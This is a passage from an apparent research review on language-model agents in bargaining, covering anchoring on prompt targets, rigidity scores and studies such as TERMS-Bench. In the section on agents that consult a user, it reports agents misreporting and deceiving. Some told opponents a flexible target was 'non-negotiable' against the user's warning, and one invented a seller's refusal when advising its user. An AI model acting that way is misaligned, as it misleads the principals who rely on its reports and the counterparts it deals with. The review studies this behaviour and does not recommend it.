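GPT-5.4 was less consistent when it went second. It refused nearly a fifth of the offers that gave it less than half, then offered the person 58 or 59 points on average. The 41 or 42 points it asked for were by then worth only about 17 to it. In 40 of its 41 refusals, it would have earned more by accepting the offer than it could have from its own counter-offer.

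Five of the 520 negotiations with GPT-5.4 ended without a deal, compared with 11 of the 130 between people. This is weak evidence about hard-coded agents, because GPT-5.4 could compromise after a refusal. The experiment was also small, with 26 participants in each version, and most participants were undergraduates.

Fu and colleagues cite two other studies with mixed results on whether people hold AI to a different standard. In a repeated ultimatum game by Borthakur and colleagues (2025), participants rejected disadvantageous offers from an AI more often than comparable offers from people. Chen and Huang (2026) had human retailers bargain with language-model suppliers over wholesale prices and quantities. Most outcomes resembled those between people, but the AI suppliers got higher prices when the retailer bore the risk of unsold stock and the two sides could exchange only structured offers.

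### Changing the share of hard-liners

Bargaining theory predicts how outcomes change with z, the probability that a party is inflexible. A study can test these predictions only if it varies how common inflexible agents are, and none of these experiments with AI agents did. They show that firm demands often succeed against opponents who can yield, which many other theories of bargaining would also predict.

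The experiment by Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer came closer, with people as the flexible players. The researchers added inflexible computer players that always made the same demand and never conceded. Some participants copied the computers' demands, as Abreu and Gul's model predicts for flexible players. Others asked from the start for only the share that such a demand would leave them. Participants also demanded more and held out longer than the model predicts. If AI agents do the same, the model would understate the losses from delay even with a correct estimate of z.

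*Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, by Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues, has the most promising method among studies of AI agents. Its agents divide a set of items that each side values differently. The researchers treat each language model as a strategy that a principal could choose, estimate how the strategies fare against one another, and look for equilibria. They also include a "tough" program that offers the other side one item of the type the program values least and never improves the offer. Two copies of this program can reach a deal only if one of them will settle for a single item.

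A program's tournament average can be a poor guide to how often principals choose it in equilibrium. Of the three programs in the table above, the fixed one has the lowest average when all are equally common. In equilibrium, however, 18 per cent of principals choose it, 82 per cent choose the late program and none choose the steady one. Each principal expects 0.26, compared with the 0.35 they would get if everyone conceded steadily. The fixed program remains a minority choice because, as in Chicken, it does well only while most opponents yield.

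Such calculations can vary the share of hard-liners without new negotiations, but they assume that the other agents don't react to the change. In Abreu and Gul's model, flexible agents concede sooner as hard-liners become more common, so payoffs measured when hard-liners are rare may no longer hold.

An experiment could test this. Researchers could hard-code a demand of 0.6 into 10, 30 or 50 per cent of the agents on each side, tell the flexible agents the percentage, and keep the penalty for delay the same. If the flexible agents also opened at 0.6, the theory would predict impasses in 1, 9 and 25 per cent of talks, and the longest successful negotiations would get shorter as the percentage rose. If the flexible agents held out just as long whatever percentage they were told, the theory would be wrong about why they hold out. The test need not cost much, since Vaccaro and colleagues paid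 an average of 39 cents in model fees per thousand negotiations over the chair.

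## Is the stubbornness of language models a strategy?

A language model can hold out even when no rule forbids it to concede. It might be bluffing, like a flexible agent in Abreu and Gul's model, or it might repeat its €84 demand only because that number is in its prompt. The transcripts could look identical in both cases, so researchers have to change the situation and see whether the model concedes more or less.

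### What strategic firmness would look like

An agent that holds out strategically should be firmer when it has more leverage, either because it loses less by waiting or because it has a better alternative to a deal. For instance, if both sides of the printer sale demand 0.6, a flexible buyer should usually give in at once if he loses twice as much by waiting as the seller does, but not if they lose the same amount.

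Such an agent should also yield once it learns that the other side can't, unless it follows a policy like Yudkowsky's of sometimes refusing greedy demands. And it should be more willing to commit itself when the other side can see the commitment, because a hidden one brings no extra benefit.

Other explanations predict different patterns. A model may anchor on a number in its prompt, so that its offers stay near that number regardless of its leverage. It may follow instructions too literally and treat a target as a limit. It may also repeat its earlier turns, because language models continue the text they are given, and a conversation that already contains the same offer four times makes a fifth more likely. In that case, clearing the history should make it more flexible. Or it may misjudge its opponent, in which case better information should change its behavior.

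### Offers that match the prompt

Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, had four small OpenAI models (GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-4o-mini and o4-mini) bargain over a house. Each model bargained against itself 100 times. The asking price was $240,000. The buyer could pay at most $235,000 and the seller could accept no less than $225,000, so the surplus was $10,000. The researchers compared the results with those of people who had bargained over the same house in an earlier study.

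People typically settled at $230,000, halfway between the limits. All four models started from about $225,000 as buyers, and GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini usually settled there. Shah and colleagues conclude that the models failed to work out how much room they had to bargain.

A simpler explanation may be that the buyers were aiming for a price given in their prompts. The buyer prompts printed in the paper give $225,000 as the buyer's "target price". The buyers couldn't see the seller's minimum and would be unlikely to hit it exactly by chance. But the printed prompts come from a later part of the study, so the prompts for these first talks may have differed.

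In that later part, the researchers varied the buyers' and sellers' leverage but kept their price limits the same. Some had good alternatives and no hurry, while others had no alternatives or needed a deal quickly. The table shows the median price, in thousands of dollars, when the prompts also described the house and recent sales nearby.

| | Strong seller | Weak seller | Strong buyer | Weak buyer |
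|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 232.5 | 232.5 | 230.0 | 233.8 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 235.0 | 235.0 | 235.0 | 235.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 225.0 | 225.0 | 225.0 | 225.0 |
| o4-mini | 226.3 | 235.0 | 235.0 | 233.8 |

A strong seller should get a higher price than a weak one, but with three of the models both got the same median price, and with o4-mini the weak seller's median was $8,700 higher. Without the description of the house, the two medians were the same for all four models. Leverage helped GPT-4.1-mini's buyer a little and made no consistent difference to the other models' buyers.

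These results fit both anchoring and literal instruction-following. The strong seller's prompt still gave $225,000 as an acceptable price, so a model that followed the prompt literally had no reason to insist on more. The seller's prompt also mentioned that the owner had bought the house for $155,000, but no model's offers moved towards that figure. This is weak evidence that the models respond to numbers that a prompt labels as targets or limits, rather than to every number it contains.

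GPT-4.1-nano was the only model that became more rigid when it had more leverage, and it did so only when the prompt described the house. Without the description, it became much more rigid when it had less leverage. Leaving out details such as the number of bedrooms would give a strategic agent no reason to reverse its tactics.

### How rigid were these models?

Shah and colleagues also score each side's rigidity from 0 to 1. On this measure, the models were far less rigid than people as buyers, scoring between 0.008 (GPT-4.1-mini) and 0.39 (GPT-4.1-nano), compared with 0.64 for people. As sellers, the models scored between 0.56 and 0.74, compared with 0.72 for people.

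However, the paper describes the score in two conflicting ways. The formula is 1 − 1.32/(|a|T), where T is the number of rounds and a is the steepness of an S-shaped curve that the researchers fit to the offers. This measures the share of the talks outside the period of fastest concessions. Elsewhere, the paper describes the score as the share of turns in which an agent refuses to concede or repeats an offer.

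The two descriptions give very different results for an inflexible type. A buyer who offers $225,000 every time has a rigidity of 1 under the second description but no meaningful score under the formula, because she never concedes and so has no period of fastest concessions.

This matters most for GPT-4.1-mini, the buyer with the lowest score. Shah and colleagues suggest that it was over-compliant. But its offers started at or centred on $225,000, which was also its median deal price, so the seller seems to have made most of the concessions. Talks also lasted only about five rounds, which leaves very few offers for estimating a four-parameter curve. We therefore can't tell from the scores whether these buyers gave way more easily than people.

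### The same style against every opponent

Stronger models might bargain more strategically. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran 13 agents through 1,800 price negotiations each in TERMS-Bench, a test they introduced in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*. The models were Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemma 4 31B, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro and, as a weaker reference, GPT-4o-mini.

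The opponent was always a program with a secret price limit, a level of urgency and a conciliatory, neutral or aggressive stance. Its six settings controlled how strongly it reacted to the agent's offers and whether the wording of its messages reflected its stance. In a third of the talks, the two sides' limits left no room for a deal.

Zhang and colleagues distinguish five styles among the agents. Some open with an ambitious price and hold it, some open that way and then concede, and some take a middle course. Others mostly accept what the opponent offers, and still others refuse deals that would have benefited them. Behaviour varied far more between agents than it did when the same agent faced different kinds of opponent, and no agent changed style when the opponent's setting changed.

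Treating every opponent alike looks like habit, but a strategic agent might also do it at first if it were flexible and copying an inflexible type, and these agents didn't know which setting they faced. How little they learned during the talks is more revealing. The strong models' estimates of the opponent's limit, urgency and stance did not improve from round to round, and some got worse. The ten models with published figures identified the stance correctly 39 to 46 per cent of the time, compared with a third for random guessing.

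All 13 agents got a smaller share when the opponent's messages were informative, with wording that reflected its stance, than when the wording was neutral. The differences ranged from 1 to 7 per cent of the surplus, and nine were statistically significant. The wording never affected the program's decisions, so an agent could have ignored it without losing anything. Zhang and colleagues think friendly messages led the agents to concede too much and pressure disrupted their bargaining.

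### Hardball opponents and simple programs

In the hardball setting, the opponent was usually aggressive, conceded less to agents that conceded to it, and sent messages that applied pressure. Most of the models got their worst results in this setting. The test also included three simple programs that gave up 1, 10 or 30 per cent of the remaining distance to their own limit with each offer. In the table, failed talks count as zero, and the hardball column leaves out talks where the opponent was under extra time pressure.

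| | Deals, when one was possible | Share of the surplus | Share against hardball opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that gives up 1% | 92% | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| Program that gives up 10% | 95% | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Program that gives up 30% | almost 100% | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52% | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98% | 0.66 | 0.58 |

The program that gives up 1 per cent per offer is not an inflexible type, although it seems almost hard-coded. Nearly all of its deals came from accepting an opponent's offer, and these deals gave it only 30 per cent of the surplus on average. An inflexible type would have refused those offers. A test of whether an agent is committed must therefore examine what it accepts as well as what it asks for.

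GPT-4o-mini had the opposite problem. It broke off 65 per cent of its talks, although a deal was impossible in only a third of them. The other side therefore lost more by dealing with it than by dealing with the program that barely lowered its price, but nothing suggests that GPT-4o-mini was holding out for better terms.

Claude Opus 4.7 got 58% of the surplus from hardball opponents and an average of 66% from the other five kinds. Even an ideal negotiator would probably get less from a tougher opponent, so the drop alone doesn't show poor judgement. The hardball opponents were programs that could still concede, so these talks don't show how an agent treats an opponent that can't.

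### What happens when a model knows its opponent

Zhang and colleagues came closer to testing this by telling some agents the opponent's actual limit, urgency and stance. They measured how far this closed the gap between the agent's payoff and that of a near-optimal reference program. Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.20 closed the whole gap, Claude Opus 4.6 closed 71 per cent of it, and GPT-4o-mini about 2 per cent.

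The strong models did much better when they knew whom they faced, so they were not simply following a fixed routine. When they didn't know, much of what they lost was due to a poor understanding of their opponent. GPT-4o-mini had the same information but couldn't use it.

Probabilities helped the agents much less than facts did. In another version, the agents received the correct probability of each possible type of opponent, given the talks so far. Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20 closed only 18 per cent of the gap, and Opus 4.7 closed 1 per cent. This is a serious weakness because an agent trying to bargain strategically usually has only such probabilities to go on when it decides how long to hold out.

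These experiments measured payoffs rather than firmness, and no agent learned that its opponent could not concede. A model that can use an opponent's price limit might still argue with a hard-coded program until the talks end.

### The stated cost of waiting

The strongest evidence that language models respond to bargaining incentives comes from negotiations over supply contracts. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between agents built on nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, including GPT-5.2, GPT-5-mini and models from the Gemini and Qwen families. A buyer and a seller had to agree on a quantity and a payment, but only the buyer knew the likely demand for the product. Both agents' prompts specified how quickly delay would shrink each side's gains.

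These stated discount factors accounted for 90 per cent of the explained variation in how the surplus was divided. A strategic agent should respond to the cost of delay in this way, and the result contrasts sharply with the house sales. The difference may come from the stronger models or from the prompts, which gave the cost as a number instead of describing a seller who needed money.

But this doesn't prove that the agents calculated when to give in. A model that had learned to associate patience with firmness would also react to the number. The agent's only information about its principal's real costs comes from the prompt, so, as Liang and Xu point out, a principal can give her agent a patience that differs from her own.

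The agents reached a deal in 98.9 per cent of talks, but took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical equilibrium. The delay lost them 21 to 34 per cent of the best possible joint gain, depending on how patient they were. At least some of the extra rounds seem to reflect a search for a better contract rather than stubbornness, because the most capable models took more rounds than the weakest (3.25 compared with 2.75) and agreed on contracts that created more value before losses from delay.

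The models' habits still affected how the surplus was split. When the same model played both sides, buyers got an average of 40 per cent of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50 per cent with Google's and 70 per cent with Alibaba's. All three companies' models played the same game with the same prompts, so incentives can't explain the difference.

TERMS-Bench also includes a small test of time pressure. Claude Opus 4.6 got 74 per cent of the surplus when its opponent was more pressed for time and 69 per cent when Opus was. GPT-4o-mini got 19 per cent in both cases. Opus may have adapted its bargaining, but an urgent opponent in this simulation accepts offers more readily, which could raise Opus's share even if it bargained the same way in both cases.

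### Repeating what worked before

A model that has reached a tolerable agreement may just stick with it. Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, studied this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash. Two agents drew on a shared stock of resources, such as wood and stone, to complete private projects. In each of four rounds, they exchanged messages and then separately decided how much to take. If together they tried to take more than the stock held, neither got anything, as when two bargainers make incompatible demands.

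When the projects stayed the same, pairs repeated their exact division of the resources in 46.5 per cent of rounds. Often they had no reason to change it. But in 339 rounds a pair avoided a clash and still missed the best joint result, and in 29.2 per cent of these it had left the division unchanged. These figures describe the pair's joint behaviour, so they don't show that either agent refused to change the division.

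The pattern fits repetition better than strategy. After a clash, pairs tried the same division again only 0.6 per cent of the time, whereas two inflexible types would have clashed in every round. An agent has nothing to gain by outlasting a partner whose goals are compatible with its own, yet pairs stuck to poor divisions more often when their goals were fully compatible (46.0 per cent) than when their goals conflicted most (28.3 per cent).

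Pairs stuck to a poor division in 40.7 per cent of cases when both agents remembered the earlier rounds, and in 15.9 per cent when one agent started each round without that history. This difference is what we would expect if the agents were repeating earlier divisions. When one agent started afresh, the pair had to work out a division again and sometimes found a better one.

In a further experiment with Qwen 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini, each agent could see the other's projects from the start. The rate of sticking to poor divisions doubled, from 23.1 to 46.7 per cent. The agents saw each other's needs but not each other's commitments, so this isn't evidence that agents become firmer when the other side can observe their commitments. Yao and colleagues suggest that the pairs settled on a plan early and didn't reopen it.

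### Firmness that the other side cannot check

The newest models in these studies also became firmer for a reason their opponents couldn't see. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that could consult a user during the talks with agents that had only written instructions. It tested GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash, and Qwen3.6 Plus, Qwen3.7 Plus and Qwen3.8 Flash, with another language model playing the user. The 11,200 runs covered seven games, including the sale of a car and the division of camping supplies.

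Agents with a user made 5.0 offers on average, compared with 2.9 for agents without one, and conceded less with each offer. They also presented flexible preferences as fixed limits more often, in 17.35 per cent of runs compared with 2.92 per cent. One user called a figure "a strong target, not a hard minimum" and warned the agent not to invent a stricter limit, but the agent then told the other side that the figure was "non-negotiable".

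Schelling would recognise the tactic, but nothing bound these agents to their claims, so at best they were bluffing. A strategic bluffer would make such claims when they were likely to work, but here the claims had almost no relation to the agent's payoff (a correlation of 0.08). The agent also talked to its user in private, and it could have told the other side that its client refused to budge whether or not it had a client to consult.

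Some of the extra firmness may have come from the users' advice. Agents with users earned 13.7 per cent more on average, but this gain disappeared when the user gave only neutral replies such as "I'll leave it to you". Advice can't explain why an agent would overstate a preference against its user's wishes, though.

Agents also sometimes invented an opponent's refusal to concede. In one run, an agent urged its user to accept an offer, saying the seller wouldn't lower the price, although the seller had never said so. A principal who relies on her agent to report whether the other side can concede may give in to a commitment that doesn't exist.

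None of the five studies tested the leading companies' current flagship models. Pan and colleagues found that models differ even within one generation. Claude Sonnet 5's payoffs hardly changed when it had a user, while those of most other models rose by a tenth or more. Results for one model therefore don't reliably predict how its successors will behave.

### Giving way too easily

Many of the same models also conceded when a strategic agent wouldn't. In the house sales, sellers built on GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-4.1-mini and o4-mini often revealed their minimum price early, against their instructions. In Liang and Xu's experiment, the weakest models agreed to contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 per cent of talks, compared with 0.6 per cent for the middle group and zero for the strongest models. Greater capability may therefore prevent this particular mistake.

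In the resource game, an agent sometimes began by telling its partner how much to take, before either knew what the other needed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted 44 per cent of these proposals, Qwen 3.5 Flash 32 per cent and GPT-5 mini 21 per cent. Yao and colleagues compare this to people accepting a good enough suggestion to avoid a longer conversation.

Stubbornness and compliance may both come from a model adopting a figure that is already in the text. It does this when it opens with the target in its prompt, repeats its last division or accepts its partner's first proposal. Whether the model looks tough or weak would then depend on which figure comes first. The studies don't test this idea directly, but it would explain how the same model can be both stubborn and compliant.

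The agents in the resource game also broke their agreements. Yao and colleagues used a language model to label the transcripts, and it flagged an abandoned agreement in 17.1 per cent of all rounds and in 41.7 per cent of rounds that ended in a clash. Its labels agreed only moderately with those of human readers. In some of these cases, an agent proposed a division and then worked out a different one in its private reasoning, without mentioning its proposal. An agent that loses track of its position in this way can't hold to it as a strategy.

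### Stubborn by accident

The cause of an agent's stubbornness may make no difference to its opponent. If a seller will ask for €84 until the talks end, the buyer faces an inflexible type, whether the seller chose that price, a template supplied it or the model is copying its last message. If the buyer cannot change the price, his best choice is still to take the remaining €16. Accidentally stubborn agents therefore count towards z, and two of them with incompatible demands reach an impasse just as two hard-coded agents do.

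They may even be more dangerous. In Sanktjohanser's model, a party that knows it can't back down has a reason to ask for less. A principal who doesn't know that her agent will treat a target as a limit may set an ambitious one, expecting the agent to come down from it later.

The cause of an agent's stubbornness matters for predicting how long it will stay firm. If the agent is repeating itself, it may become flexible when the other side starts a new conversation. If it is following a number in its prompt, it will probably ask for the same price again. The cause also determines the remedy. A principal can rewrite the target, clear the history, give the agent facts about its opponent or choose a model that bargains differently. If the agent were holding out strategically, the principal would have to change its incentives, for example by raising the stated cost of delay.
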